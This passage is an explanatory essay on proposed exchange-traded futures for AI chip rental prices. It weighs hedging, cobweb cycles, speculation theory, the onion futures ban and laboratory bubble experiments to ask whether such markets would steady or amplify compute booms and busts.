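# Whether Futures Markets for Computing Power Would Amplify Booms and Busts

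## What compute futures are and how a boom and bust would be measured

Compute futures are exchange-traded contracts whose value depends on the rental price of AI chips. "Compute" is the industry's word for processing power, and companies usually price it by the GPU-hour, which is one hour's rent of a particular chip model. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that train and run most AI models. The companies that rent them out are hyperscalers, very large cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, and neoclouds, smaller firms that build data centres, often with borrowed money. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates US futures exchanges. A footnote in the CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) gives Federico Bandi's estimate that the world's installed AI compute provides services worth $430 billion to $1.3 trillion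 a year. Even the lower figure equals 1.4% of US GDP.

Rental prices for AI chips swing widely. The news site Semafor reported in spring 2026 that the hourly price of Nvidia's Blackwell chip had doubled since February, and that the price of the older H100 had risen 63% in a month, according to the data firm Ornn. These swings are a risk for anyone who rents chips or rents them out, and futures are the usual way to pass on such a risk. People disagree about whether futures trading would steady the AI economy or make its booms and busts larger.

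### The contract

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a later date for a price set today, which the buyer does not pay up front. The buyer gains if the market price ends above the agreed price, and the seller, whose side is called a short position, gains if it ends below. Each side's gain is the other's loss. The exchange standardises every term except the price, so strangers can trade the same contract and either side can get out early by making the opposite trade.

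On 11 August 2026, CME Group, the Chicago company that runs several of the main US futures exchanges, and Silicon Data, a firm that tracks chip rents, announced two compute futures contracts. One tracks the rental price of Nvidia's H100 chip and the other that of the newer B200. CME Group (2026) planned to open trading on 5 October on NYMEX, its energy exchange. That date passed without a launch, and in November CME Group's *Compute Futures* web page still described the contracts as pending regulatory review.

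Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, or one chip running nonstop for an average month. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) calculates this as 365 days divided by 12 and multiplied by 24 hours. The smallest price change, called a tick, is one cent per GPU-hour, or $7.30 per contract. CME plans a separate contract for each month, up to 36 months ahead.

The contracts settle in cash, so nobody delivers a chip or an hour of time on one. At the end, the losing side pays the difference between the agreed price and a settlement index. The index here is Silicon Data's published figure for on-demand rents at neoclouds, which excludes the hyperscalers.

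Since neither side pays up front, the exchange requires both to deposit collateral, called margin, to make sure that the loser can pay. As the price moves, the exchange transfers money from the losing traders' accounts to the winning traders' accounts, and a trader whose deposit runs low must top it up or lose the position. Margin also gives futures their leverage. If a hypothetical $300 deposit supports a contract on $1,825 of rent, a 10% move in the price brings a gain or loss of $182.50, about 61% of the deposit.

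The 36 monthly prices form a forward curve. If next month's contract trades at $2.50 an hour, the one a year out at $2.20 and the last at $1.40, traders expect a steady decline, perhaps because better chips are on the way. The curve is a rough forecast at best. When many chip owners want to sell futures to protect themselves against falling rents and few people want to buy them, the owners have to sell below the price they expect, which makes the whole curve too low as a forecast.

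According to *Can't Get Enough 'Compute'?* (Kutler, 2026), Silicon Data began publishing a curve in April 2026, and the prediction-market company Kalshi followed in July with curves for three Nvidia chips. Kalshi's curves are reference prices that nobody can trade directly. Wood Mackenzie, an energy research firm, still lists the lack of a reliable curve as a problem for banks and developers making long-term decisions about data centres.

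### One hedge, worked through

A hedger is a trader who uses futures to offset a price risk that their business already has. For example, a neocloud has one chip to rent out next March, and an AI developer will need one chip that month. The neocloud sells one March contract and the developer buys one. At an illustrative price of $2.50 an hour, each contract covers 730 hours × $2.50 = $1,825 of rent. A B200 chip cost far more to rent in spring 2026. Semafor found that bettors on Kalshi gave a 40% chance to a rent of at least $5.91 an hour, at which one contract would cover about $4,300.

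| Index at settlement | Rent for the month | Neocloud's futures result | Neocloud's total income | Developer's futures result | Developer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1,460 | +$365 | $1,825 | −$365 | $1,825 |
| $2.50 | $1,825 | 0 | $1,825 | 0 | $1,825 |
| $3.00 | $2,190 | −$365 | $1,825 | +$365 | $1,825 |

If the price falls to $2.00, the neocloud earns $365 less from its customer and makes it back on the futures. The developer pays $365 less in rent but loses that saving on the futures. If the price rises to $3.00, the neocloud loses its extra rental income on the futures, and the developer's gain on the futures covers the 20% increase in its rent. At either price, the neocloud receives and the developer pays a net $1,825, as both intended when they signed. Each would have done better without the futures in one of the two cases.

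In this example the two hedgers cancel out, so they need nobody else. Real hedgers seldom match so neatly. A neocloud with a new data centre may want to sell three years of rent, while a developer may want cover for next quarter only. Speculators, who accept price risk in the hope of profit, take the other side of the trades that hedgers leave unmatched. Frank Partnoy, a Berkeley law professor and former derivatives designer quoted in Transformer's *Will bets on price of compute help or harm AI economy*, says that a hedge needs "enough people willing to bet against you". He also says that a market built for hedgers will inevitably attract people who simply want to bet.

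The table leaves out two things, the first of which is timing. A neocloud that hedges 1,000 chips for a year sells 12,000 contracts, covering $21.9 million of rent. If all twelve monthly prices jump by 50 cents in the first week, the neocloud must find $4.38 million in margin almost at once, while the offsetting higher rents arrive over the following year. It has lost nothing overall but could still run out of cash. Margin spirals can begin this way, as forced trades push the price further.

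The other is basis risk, the risk that the index moves differently from the price the hedger pays or earns. If the index falls to $2.00 but the neocloud can get only $1.80 because its location is awkward or its network is slow, it collects $1,314 in rent and $365 on the futures. That is $146 short of the $1,825 it thought it had locked in. The result is worse if the index rises to $2.70 while the neocloud's own rent slips to $2.30. It then loses $146 on the futures on top of the lower rent, and would have done better with no hedge. Basis risk could be large here because the biggest AI companies negotiate their rents in private contracts that the index does not cover.

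### Who wants the market

Neoclouds have the clearest reason to want compute futures, because they borrow to buy chips and repay the loans from rental income. A better chip or a more efficient algorithm can leave them with the debt but without the income. Brett Harrison, who runs Architect Financial Technologies, which has its own plans for compute futures, told Transformer that neoclouds have had to become "their own broker, their own insurance company, their own hedger". Lenders would also like a forward price so they could value the rents that are supposed to repay their loans.

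It is less clear how much hedging this would produce. According to Interconnect's *Five Interesting Things about the White House AI Action Plan*, neoclouds such as CoreWeave build large clusters only after a big AI lab has committed for at least three years. A neocloud that rents out its cluster at a fixed price for three years has little price risk until the deal ends, which is past the end of CME's 36-month list. The natural sellers are operators with uncommitted chips and new operators that want to build without a big lab's commitment. Don Wilson, founder of the trading firm DRW, argues that risk-management tools would cut the cost of capital for the whole industry. He may be right, but he has a financial interest in the question because DRW has invested in Silicon Data.

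AI developers such as Anthropic face the opposite risk. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that compute cost the company $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, including $5.0 billion under short-term commitments. Compute took 58% of revenue, up from 48% the quarter before. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports an operating loss of $567 million, after a $974 million profit. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to short-term compute, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals, and also cited $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations.

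Futures would have been a partial remedy at most. Had Anthropic bought them early, their gains would have offset any later rise in market rents. But they would not have removed a premium already in the price when it bought, or produced any more chips. At $2.50 an hour, $5.0 billion buys 2 billion GPU-hours, so fully hedging that one quarter would take about 2.7 million contracts. A young market could hardly absorb an order that large without a jump in price.

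The White House wants the market for a different reason. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which the document archive AGORA reproduces as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), it recommended "improving the financial market for compute" so that startups and academics could get access to large-scale computing. A buyer of compute at that scale, the plan argues, must often sign a long contract with a hyperscaler, which most academics and many startups cannot afford, and spot and forward markets have solved the same problem for other commodities. (The spot price is the price for use now.)

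CME's contracts are only loosely connected to that aim. A cash-settled future pays a university lab when rents rise, but the lab must still find someone with spare chips. Interconnect notes that a newly finished cluster almost never has capacity left for such buyers. A public price might help by making it easier for owners to resell spare hours in small lots, but that benefit would come from a better spot market.

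Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, is preparing a rival compute futures contract with Ornn. Semafor expects market-makers such as Citadel Securities and Jane Street to join. These firms continuously quote buying and selling prices and profit from the difference. The hyperscalers may well stay out. Wilson has said that they benefit from opaque and bundled pricing, and Semafor considered it significant that CoreWeave, whose founders once ran energy hedge funds, had no busy compute-trading desk. The hyperscalers' absence would matter for the argument about booms and busts because companies that own or rent chips know things about supply and demand that outsiders do not. If such companies do not trade, the futures price will mostly reflect what speculators think of AI.

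### Three measures of amplification

People who disagree about compute futures often mean different things by "amplify." Here it means that spot prices, the gap between price and fundamental value, or capacity building would swing more with futures than without them.

Spot volatility is the easiest to measure. It can be calculated as the standard deviation of daily or weekly percentage changes in the rental price over a period such as a year. Isolating the effect of futures is harder, because nobody can observe the same year with and without them. The H100's rental price rose 63% in a month before any of CME's contracts had traded, so large price swings after the launch would, by themselves, be little evidence that futures caused them.

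Fundamental value is what an asset is worth on the income it can be expected to earn. Suppose a chip should bring in $1,000 a month after running costs for 36 months, and that investors discount future money at 1% a month. The chip is then worth about $30,100. If buyers pay $40,000, the price stands 33% above fundamental value. Change the expected income to $700 a month and the same $40,000 is 90% too high. In a laboratory market the experimenter sets the income and knows the gap exactly. For real chips somebody has to guess it, and a forward curve is a tempting guess, since it puts a number on every month's rent. But if traders are too optimistic, the curve is too high as well, and a chip valued from the curve will look fairly priced in the middle of a bubble. (For the rent itself, the nearest equivalent of fundamental value is the rate at which the hours customers want match the hours on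 offer.)

Of these measures, swings in how much computing capacity is built each year have the largest consequences outside finance. One industry might install 100,000 chips in each of four years, while another installs 50,000, 150,000, 180,000 and then 20,000. Both end with 400,000, but the second industry's yearly installations have a standard deviation of about 67,000, and its last year is a collapse for builders, chip makers and their lenders. Transformer reports that the Bank for International Settlements, which advises central banks, warned of this sort of outcome in 2026, when it said disappointing returns on AI could end in a "protracted investment bust".

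A futures market can improve one of these measures and worsen another. Suppose that a temporary shortage lifts the rent that would balance supply and demand from $2.50 to $3.00 for two months, while neoclouds leave their posted rates at $2.50. Volatility is zero, but the price is 50 cents too low and customers queue. If a visible futures price prompts the neoclouds to raise their rates to $3.00 at once, volatility rises and the gap closes. Most economists would accept the extra volatility in exchange for a more accurate price.

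The reverse case is more worrying. If the forward curve is stable but too high, neoclouds can sell three years of rent at those prices, borrow against the locked-in income and build data centres. Rents may stay steady during construction, so the first measure shows no problem. The builders are also protected, because the buyers of the futures will cover the shortfall when rents drop. There is still a surplus of chips, however, and building stops. Hedging shifts the loss from the builders to the buyers of the futures, and may make the surplus larger by encouraging companies to build when they would otherwise have held back.

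If the forward curve had been about right, the same hedges would have steadied construction, because a neocloud with secured income can keep building through a short dip in rents that would make an unhedged rival stop. Whether hedging steadies or destabilises construction therefore depends a good deal on how accurate the forward price is. Rama Cont, an Oxford professor of mathematical finance, told Transformer that the main danger lies in the debt behind the data centres, which exists with or without futures. If he is right, a crash in AI investment after the contracts launch would not show that they caused it. The test would be whether building rose higher and fell further than it would have with the debt alone.

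## How slow-to-build supply makes price cycles and how a forward price changes them

A large data centre can take a year or two to build, so the chips coming onto the market today reflect what builders expected when they started. If builders all expect high rents to last, their data centres open at about the same time and push rents down. Economists call this a cobweb cycle and have studied it since the 1930s, mostly in farming. Futures give builders a forward price to plan on, besides the current price.

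### The cobweb model

QuantEcon's *The Cobweb Model*, an online lecture, explains the cycle with soybeans. Farmers see a high price and plant more. The next harvest floods the market, the price drops, farmers plant less, and the price climbs again. (On a graph of supply and demand, the path from one price to the next looks like a spider's web.)

Two equations can produce the cycle. Let P be the price and Q the quantity. Buyers pay P = 10 − Q, so each extra unit lowers the price by 1. Producers supply Q = 1.2 × P(t−1), where P(t−1) is the price in the previous period. If the price starts at its equilibrium of 10 ÷ 2.2, or about 4.55, it stays there.

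Suppose a brief jump in demand lifts the price to 5.00. Producers respond with 1.2 × 5 = 6 units, which buyers will take only at a price of 4.00. At 4.00 producers supply just 4.8 units, and the price rises to 5.20. Each new price is on the opposite side of 4.55 from the one before, and 1.2 times as far away. *The Cobweb Theorem* (Ezekiel, 1938) distinguishes three cases: the swings die out if this factor is below 1, repeat forever if it equals 1, and grow if it is above 1.

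If there is also a futures price for the coming period, producers plan on a blend, with weight w on the futures price and 1 − w on the last price. A neocloud that has sold part of its future capacity on the futures market has good reason to give the futures price some weight, because that part will earn the futures price. If the futures price is accurate, at 4.55, only the weight on the last price carries the old error forward, and the factor becomes 1.2(1 − w). The cycle dies out once w exceeds one sixth. A fairly small minority of producers could therefore end the cycle by planning on the futures price, even if everyone else kept planning on the last price.

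"Accurate" could also mean that the futures price correctly forecasts the next price, taking into account the mistakes of producers who ignore futures. Producers who follow futures would then supply more whenever the others were about to supply too little. The factor becomes 1.2(1 − w) ÷ (1 + 1.2w), and a weight of one twelfth is enough to stop the swings from growing.

A futures price that extrapolates recent price changes makes the swings worse. Suppose traders expect a quarter of the last price change to happen again, so that the futures price is P(t−1) + 0.25 × [P(t−1) − P(t−2)], and all producers plan on it. If p(t) is the distance from 4.55, P(t) − 4.55, then p(t) = −1.5p(t−1) + 0.3p(t−2). The swings soon grow by a factor of about 1.68 each period, compared with 1.2 without a futures market.

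| Producers plan on | Period 0 | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last price | 5.00 | 4.00 | 5.20 | 3.76 | 5.49 |
| Half the last price, half an accurate futures price | 5.00 | 4.27 | 4.71 | 4.45 | 4.60 |
| A futures price that extrapolates | 5.00 | 3.86 | 5.70 | 2.60 | 7.81 |

In the bottom row, the price would fall below zero in period 5, where the equations no longer apply. If traders instead expected a quarter of the last price change to reverse, the swings would shrink by about 45% each period. So whether the futures market reduces the swings depends on whether traders expect a price change to continue or reverse.

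The weight w may not stay fixed either. *Stability and Cycles in a Cobweb Model with Heterogeneous Expectations* (Lasselle, Svizzero and Tisdell, 2005) mixes agents who forecast rationally with agents who rely on recent prices. It extends a 1997 model by William Brock and Cars Hommes in which good forecasts cost money. When prices are stable, the last price is nearly as good a guide and costs nothing, so people stop paying for forecasts and the price swings return. A futures market would give builders a forecast almost for free, though traders would still have to pay for their research.

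### Chips last longer than soybeans

The biggest difference between this model and the compute market is that chips last for years. A farmer's crop is gone by the next harvest, but the supply of GPU-hours comes from every chip that owners have installed and not yet retired.

Durability by itself dampens price swings. Suppose the demand curve is the same, but a quarter of all chips wear out each period. Builders replace the normal amount and order 1.2 extra units for every unit by which the last price exceeded 4.55. If capacity is 1 unit too high, the price is 1 too low. Retirements then remove 0.25 units of the surplus and builders order 1.2 units less than normal, which leaves capacity 0.45 units too low, so each swing is less than half the size of the one before.

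A longer construction time makes the swings grow again. If new capacity takes two periods to arrive, builders who see a shortage place orders, then order again a period later because nothing has arrived and the shortage remains. The swings grow by about 10% a period, and a full cycle takes about five periods, compared with two in the soybean version. Builders could avoid this by counting what their rivals have under construction, but rivals have reasons not to disclose this. A futures price could help if its traders knew what was under construction.

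Busts also last longer than booms when capital is durable, because construction can't fall below zero. If chips last five years, about a fifth retire in an average year. With flat demand and no new building, a 20% surplus would take close to a year to disappear.

For the same reason, a builder needs to know much more than the next price. If a data centre takes 18 months to open, CME's planned 36-month list would cover only its first 18 months of rent. The model also holds demand constant, which is a strange assumption for AI.

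### H100 rents from 2023 to late 2026

No single public price series covers the H100's whole history, and the available ones measure different things. The *Spot-Contract Composite Index*, from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, combines spot and contract prices. The firm's *The Great GPU Shortage* introduced another index in 2026, which tracks one-year rentals and relies on surveys of neoclouds and their customers. Akash Network, a company that sells computing power, quotes figures from the one-year series. Ornn's index, on which Intercontinental Exchange plans to base futures, appears in LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows*.

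| Date | Measure | H100 rent per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | SemiAnalysis composite | $6.62 |
| First quarter of 2024 | SemiAnalysis composite | $5.78 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | SemiAnalysis composite | $4.77 |
| Third quarter of 2024 | SemiAnalysis composite | $4.44 |
| October 2025 | SemiAnalysis one-year contract | $1.70 |
| March 2026 | SemiAnalysis one-year contract | $2.35 |
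| March 2026 | SemiAnalysis composite | $2.82 |
| 25 May 2026 | Ornn | $2.94 |

Ornn's price fell 3% to 9% after its May peak, according to LeoDex. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives advertised prices from 75 providers for the autumn. The median for a group of 2020–2023 chips that includes the H100 rose from $1.35 in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. Over the same two years, the median for older chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06, and the median for the newest chips rose from $2.12 to $5.45. Most of the newest models were barely on the market in October 2024, so the change in the mix probably explains much of that rise.

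The first half of this history looks like a cobweb cycle. A shortage pushed rents up in 2023, buyers ordered chips in huge numbers, and rents fell as the chips arrived. The two years from peak to trough also roughly match the time it takes to order chips and open a data centre. However, some of the fall would have happened anyway, because an old chip rents for less once a better one is available, as the drop in Sarı's oldest group suggests.

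The rebound fits the model much less well. Rents in the model recover because low prices made builders cut back, but the large cloud companies kept increasing their spending on data centres through 2024 and 2025. Akash Network attributes the rise in early 2026 to demand, saying that on-demand capacity had sold out and customers who had it were keeping it. In any case, one fall and one partial recovery are too little evidence to establish a cycle.

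Akash also mentions that throughout 2025 people in the market expected H100 rents to keep falling, as the extrapolating trader in the table above would. A forward curve in October 2025 that continued the trend from $1.70 would have discouraged building just before a shortage. But traders with money at stake might have seen the demand coming, so the effect of a forward curve depends on what sort of forecasts speculators tend to make.

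### Friedman, Muth and Kaldor

In a 1953 essay on exchange rates, Milton Friedman gave what is still the standard argument that speculators calm prices. Speculators make money by buying when the price is low, which raises it, and selling when it is high, which lowers it, so those who make money narrow the swings. To widen the swings, they would have to buy high and sell low, and they would lose money until they gave up.

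The argument works in the cobweb model. In period 4 of the top row, the price is 5.49 and producers are about to oversupply, which will lower it to 3.41. If next period's futures also trade at 5.49, anyone who understands the cycle can sell them and gain about 2.07 per unit. As more traders do this, the futures price falls, producers who watch it plan less output, and the glut shrinks.

In 1961 John Muth proposed the limiting case, rational expectations, in which people's forecasts are on average as good as the best economic model of the market. If producers expect a price E, they supply 1.2E and the price turns out to be 10 − 1.2E. The forecast is right only if E = 10 − 1.2E, so E is again about 4.55. Random shocks such as bad weather still move the price, but it no longer cycles.

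*Populists versus theorists* (Jacks 2007), a study of two centuries of argument over commodity speculation, compares the two kinds of forecast. Producers in its model without futures adjust their forecast part of the way towards the latest price, while forecasts in its model with futures are rational. For nearly every plausible set of parameters, prices vary less with futures. The exception is when producers hardly react to the latest price, because such producers don't cause a cobweb. But the comparison assumes, rather than shows, that a futures market makes forecasts rational.

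Nicholas Kaldor published the main objection to Friedman's argument in 1939, fourteen years before Friedman made it. Kaldor pointed out that even if losing speculators leave, new ones can keep replacing them. Skilled speculators can then earn a steady profit by predicting what the crowd will do next rather than what the commodity is worth. A trader who expects enthusiasm for AI to grow can buy an overpriced futures contract and sell it to a later buyer at a still higher price. The trader makes money even though the price has moved further from the right level.

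Friedman's argument depends on the supply of losing traders running out, which takes time when a commodity is fashionable, and compute is very fashionable. But traders can't talk up the price of a contract much if it settles within days. The speculation Kaldor described has the most room in contracts that expire in two or three years, which are the ones that matter to someone planning a data centre.

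### The onion ban

Congress created an unusual test of these ideas in 1958, when it banned onion futures, which traded on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Growers and dealers had complained about speculators, and a Senate committee blamed futures trading for "severe and unwarranted fluctuations" in onion prices. The ban is still in force, so researchers can compare onion prices before, during and after futures trading.

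Northern US growers harvest onions in late summer and can store them for only about seven months. Any left when the Texas crop arrives in spring lose much of their value. If the price is too low in the autumn, people eat too many onions and the price has to jump in March.

Holbrook Working, a Stanford economist, thought that futures had reduced these jumps. His *Price Effects of Futures Trading* (1960) used data he had compiled for the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which was not a neutral party. He compared eleven pre-war seasons without futures, nine post-war seasons with substantial hedging and four with little. With each season's average price set at 100, Michigan growers' prices typically rose from 80 in September to 141 in March in the seasons without futures, but only from 87 to 109 in those with substantial hedging.

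The average gap between the highest and lowest price within March fell from $1.19 a sack to $0.57, while the January gap grew from $0.46 to $0.66. Working concluded that corrections were coming earlier, when they could be smaller. For example, a stock that would normally last three weeks can last four if consumption falls by a quarter. If dealers notice the same shortfall four weeks earlier, seven weeks' stock has to last eight, so consumption has to fall by only an eighth.

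The seasons with little hedging are important to his case because they also came after the war, yet prices in them rose from 68 to 162, even more steeply than before the war. This suggests that hedging, rather than some general post-war improvement, had calmed the market, but there were only four such seasons. In 1963, *Onions Revisited*, an article by Roger Gray, another Stanford economist, seemed to settle the matter by reporting that the old seasonal pattern had returned after the ban.

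In 1973, Aaron Johnson of the University of Wisconsin added seven more crop years in a study for the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), *Effects of Futures Trading on Price Performance in the Cash Onion Market*. Only the 1958 crop, sold while the ban was going through, showed the return that Gray had seen. After that, the seasonal pattern was the same as in the futures years. Johnson also calculated how much prices should vary within a season if they rose only by the cost of storage. Actual variation was 1.9 times that amount in 1930–40, 1.4 times in 1949–57 with futures, and 1.3 times in 1959–67 without them. The market's improvement after the 1930s, whatever its cause, persisted without futures.

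Much of the pre-war instability in onion prices came from the 1931 crop. Adjusted for farm prices, onions averaged $2.69 a sack that season and no more than $1.15 in any other season of the decade. With 1931 excluded, the USDA study no longer found a clear change in prices at any point from 1930 to 1968. Working's most striking comparison also depends on that crop. The largest price range within a season was $7.24 a sack without futures and $3.13 with substantial hedging, but the $7.24 is from 1931. The next largest range in his tables is about $3.36, from 1934.

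Jesse (1973), a companion study, also found no difference in onion prices before, during and after futures trading. Jacks later read the evidence as mildly favourable to futures, though the numbers are mixed. The average monthly price change was about 19% in the five years before the ban and 20% in the five years after. Overall variation around the average price fell after the ban, which Jacks attributes mainly to a large rise in the average price, but also to the after-effects of the Korean War. Only the one-year comparison clearly favours futures, with the average monthly change rising from 16% to 25%, but it relies on the transitional year that had misled Gray.

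In a cobweb, prices should alternately rise and fall from year to year. The USDA study's most useful result for understanding building cycles is that onion prices changed direction in seven of the nine years with futures and in seven of the nine years after the ban. A forward price apparently did not stop the alternation. There may have been no cobweb, though, because a series of random numbers also changes direction two thirds of the time, or in six years out of nine.

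Growers may also have given futures little weight. In spring they could look up a futures price for the coming crop, but Working shows that most hedging took place in autumn, after the harvest. The market was thin at planting time, so w in the model was probably small. The same could happen in a compute market if most trading were in contracts for the next few months and little in the distant contracts that builders need.

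The wider record in Jacks looks more favorable to futures. Seasonal price swings shrank after all sixteen futures launches in the study, from Chicago wheat in the nineteenth century to Jakarta rubber in the 1980s. Over five-year windows, the average monthly price change fell after thirteen of the launches. Some of these comparisons favor futures unfairly, because the years before the copper, silver, lead and zinc launches include the crash of the early 1930s.

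Berlin is a cleaner case because other cities can serve as controls. Germany banned grain futures there from 1897 until 1900. The average daily change in the wheat price rose from 0.34% before the ban to 0.52% during it, then fell to 0.38% afterward. In the first year of the ban, prices became slightly more variable in Berlin but less variable in Liverpool and New York. When futures returned, prices became less variable in Berlin but not in the other two cities. This is still evidence from one commodity in one city, and the Spanish-American War took place during the ban.

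Onion prices have remained volatile without futures trading. Time magazine reported that they rose 400% between October 2006 and April 2007, then fell 96% by March 2008. This episode, which defenders of speculation like to cite, shows only that weather and overplanting can cause huge swings without futures traders. Miljkovic and Olson (2023) report in *The Impacts of Futures Markets on Commodity Prices In(Stability)* that research from the 1970s found more variable prices for commodities with futures markets than for those without. They note that this does not mean futures were the cause. Exchanges have good reason to list contracts where prices already move a lot, as they now plan to do with compute.

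### Bubbles in the laboratory

Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by running the same market with and without futures, and they know the asset's fundamental value because they set it.

Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams designed the standard experiment in 1988. Participants trade a share that pays a dividend after each of 15 rounds and is then worthless. In one common version, the dividend is equally likely to be 0, 8, 28 or 60 cents, averaging 24 cents, so a share is worth $3.60 at the start and loses 24 cents of value each round. Although the participants all know this, 14 of the study's 22 markets produced a bubble, with prices climbing well above the value of the remaining dividends and then crashing. Bubbles were less common among participants who had taken part before, but did not disappear.

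An earlier experiment had suggested that futures could help. In 1984 Robert Forsythe, Thomas Palfrey and Charles Plott had people trade an asset that lasted two periods and paid different traders different amounts. Without futures, participants had to play through the second period several times to learn what the asset should be worth in the first. When they could trade second-period futures during the first period, prices approached the right level sooner.

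In 1995 David Porter and Vernon Smith added a futures contract expiring in round 8 to the 15-round bubble market, so traders had a price for the middle of the experiment from the start. Bubbles became smaller but still occurred. In 2006 Charles Noussair and Steven Tucker used a separate futures contract for every round, and the bubbles in the spot market disappeared, probably because the contracts made traders reason backwards from the end. A trader pricing the share for round 15, when one dividend remains, will notice that it is worth about 24 cents and can then work out its value in round 14.

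However, the futures prices could be badly wrong. Tucker, Noussair and Xu later tested a single futures contract that expired in the last round. It reduced mispricing in the spot market among a group of participants prone to bubbles, and made no difference in a group that was not. The futures contract traded well above its value. Participants who did better on a test of careful reasoning also earned more. This is close to what Kaldor described, because more skilful traders profited while the futures price stayed wrong, although the spot market still improved in the bubble-prone group.

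No one builds anything in these experiments, so an inflated futures price cannot cause overbuilding, as it could in compute. The value of a share with one dividend left is also much easier to work out than the rent of an H100 in 2029. The experiments show that futures can help people use information they already have, but most of the information about distant chip rents does not exist yet.

*The effect of futures markets on the stability of commodity prices* (de Jong, Sonnemans and Tuinstra, 2022) reports the experiment closest to a commodity market. Its participants forecast prices in a spot market and a futures market that affect each other. The spot market has negative feedback, because a high forecast leads producers to supply more, which lowers the price, as in the cobweb. The futures market has positive feedback, because a high forecast leads speculators to buy, which raises the price.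 De Jong and colleagues warn that positive feedback makes a market prone to bubbles and crashes.

They then varied how strongly the two markets affected each other. This link is stronger with more speculators, and weaker when storage is costly or speculators dislike risk. Spot prices became steadier when the link was weak and less stable when it was strong. This helps explain why studies of real commodities disagree, since the strength of the link may differ between the markets studied.

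The cobweb equations roughly show why this happens. Suppose everyone still expects the last price to continue, and speculators raise the spot price by c for every unit by which they expect it to exceed 4.55. The factor of −1.2 then becomes −1.2 + c. At c = 1.2, the two effects cancel out and the price returns to 4.55 at once. The swings die out for any c between 0.2 and 2.2. Above 2.2, the speculators' effect outweighs the producers' by so much that the price keeps moving away from 4.55 in one direction.

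In most commodities, storage provides much of that link, because a speculator can buy the goods now and sell them later. Nobody can store an hour of chip time, so c may be close to zero for compute. If so, futures would mainly affect what people decide to build, and w would matter most.

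## Whether futures trading can move the rental price today

A futures trade has no direct effect on today's (spot) prices, which are usually what people mean when they blame speculators for expensive petrol or bread. When two traders agree on a price for next March, the agreement alone doesn't change how much anyone produces or uses. It can move the spot price only if it changes what somebody does with the real good, and for most commodities that happens through storage.

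### Storage and the carry trade

Let S be the spot price, F the futures price for delivery in one year, r the interest rate and k the cost of storing one unit for the year. A trader can borrow money, buy the good, store it and sell a futures contract to fix the price at which it will leave the warehouse. This costs S(1 + r) + k and brings in F. Whenever

F > S(1 + r) + k,

the trade earns a profit with no price risk, and traders will repeat it until the profit is gone.

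Suppose oil costs $100 a barrel, the interest rate is 4% and a year's storage costs $5, so that buying a barrel and keeping it for a year costs $109. If speculators bid the one-year futures price up to $115, a trader can buy a barrel, sell a futures contract and lock in a $6 profit. These trades raise the spot price and lower the futures price. If each million barrels put into storage moves each price by $1, the profit disappears after about 2.9 million barrels, with the spot price at $102.94 and the futures price at $112.06. The speculators have raised today's price by almost $3 without buying any oil themselves. A year later, the stored oil returns to the market and lowers the price.

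The link between futures and spot prices is weaker when futures are cheap. Owners of oil can then sell from their tanks and buy futures to replace it, which lowers the spot price, but only until the tanks are empty. Most owners stop well before then, because a refinery that runs out of crude has to shut down. Economists call the benefit of having oil on hand the convenience yield, and it explains why people store some oil even when the futures price is below the spot price.

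### How sensible speculators can destabilise a price

Friedman argued that speculators who widen price swings lose money. Hart and Kreps (1986), in *Price Destabilizing Speculation*, describe a market in which rational, competing speculators profit on average and still make the price less stable.

In their example, 100 units of a crop arrive every period. The price is $10 when demand is low, but in one period out of a hundred demand is enormous and the price is $1,000. A warning always appears in the period before high demand. It also appears before one in eleven low-demand periods, so nine in ten warnings are false. Speculators who see a warning can store up to 50 units, and three in five stored units survive.

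Buying on a warning is sensible. A unit that costs $10 has a one-in-ten chance of becoming 0.6 units that sell for $1,000 each, so it returns about $65 on average. But the warning usually proves false, and if no new one follows, the speculators sell their 30 surviving units into a market that already has 100, and the price drops to $9. This happens about 8% of the time. The speculators' only effect is to add this dip, since the $1,000 peaks stay as high as before.

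Hart and Kreps acknowledge that they chose the numbers in their example to produce this result. The stored crop can't lower the peak price because buyers in the rare periods will take any amount at $1,000, whereas with ordinary demand it would. They believe that speculators in real markets probably smooth the rare large price changes but add many small fluctuations that have no visible cause afterwards. Better foresight is not a reliable cure, because seeing only a little further ahead can make matters worse. Speculation is sure to help if speculators can see very far ahead, or if they have no foresight and demand in each period is independent of the last. Even then, it helps only in the weak sense that it never pushes the price below its old minimum.

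The rare event in the example could be a war, a famine or a radical change in technology. People predict such events much more often than they happen, and each prediction gives speculators a reason to stock up and later to sell. Predictions of this kind are common in AI. But the price in the example dips to $9 only because speculators can store the crop from one period to the next.

Regulators usually have to decide whether to let in more speculators, not whether to allow speculation at all. *Informational Externalities and Welfare-Reducing Speculation* (Stein 1987) models that decision. In the model, spot traders own the grain silos and can tell when a disturbance to supply is temporary. The newcomers own no silos and can trade only futures, but they have some private information about lasting changes, such as how much land farmers are planting with wheat. When the newcomers are optimistic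 about the price, they buy futures. The spot traders sell them the contracts and, at no risk, store the same amount of wheat to deliver, so the silos end up holding as much wheat as if the newcomers owned some of them.

The market becomes steadier if the newcomers' information is perfect, because more people then share the risk. It also becomes steadier if they have no private information. The newcomers do harm when they have some private information but it is imperfect. Before they arrive, spot traders can work out the lasting disturbance to the price by subtracting the temporary one, which they know about. Afterwards the price also reflects the newcomers' mistakes, which spot traders cannot separate out, so they become cautious and take smaller positions.

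The damage can be large. Stein gives the main disturbances a variance of 1, so without storage the price change between the two periods would also have a variance of about 1. If the spot traders' willingness to store is 3 on Stein's scale, they alone reduce that variance to about 0.02. When many partly informed newcomers join them, it rises to 0.33, about sixteen times as high. An increase this large requires that there be few spot traders and that a little extra uncertainty can scare them away.

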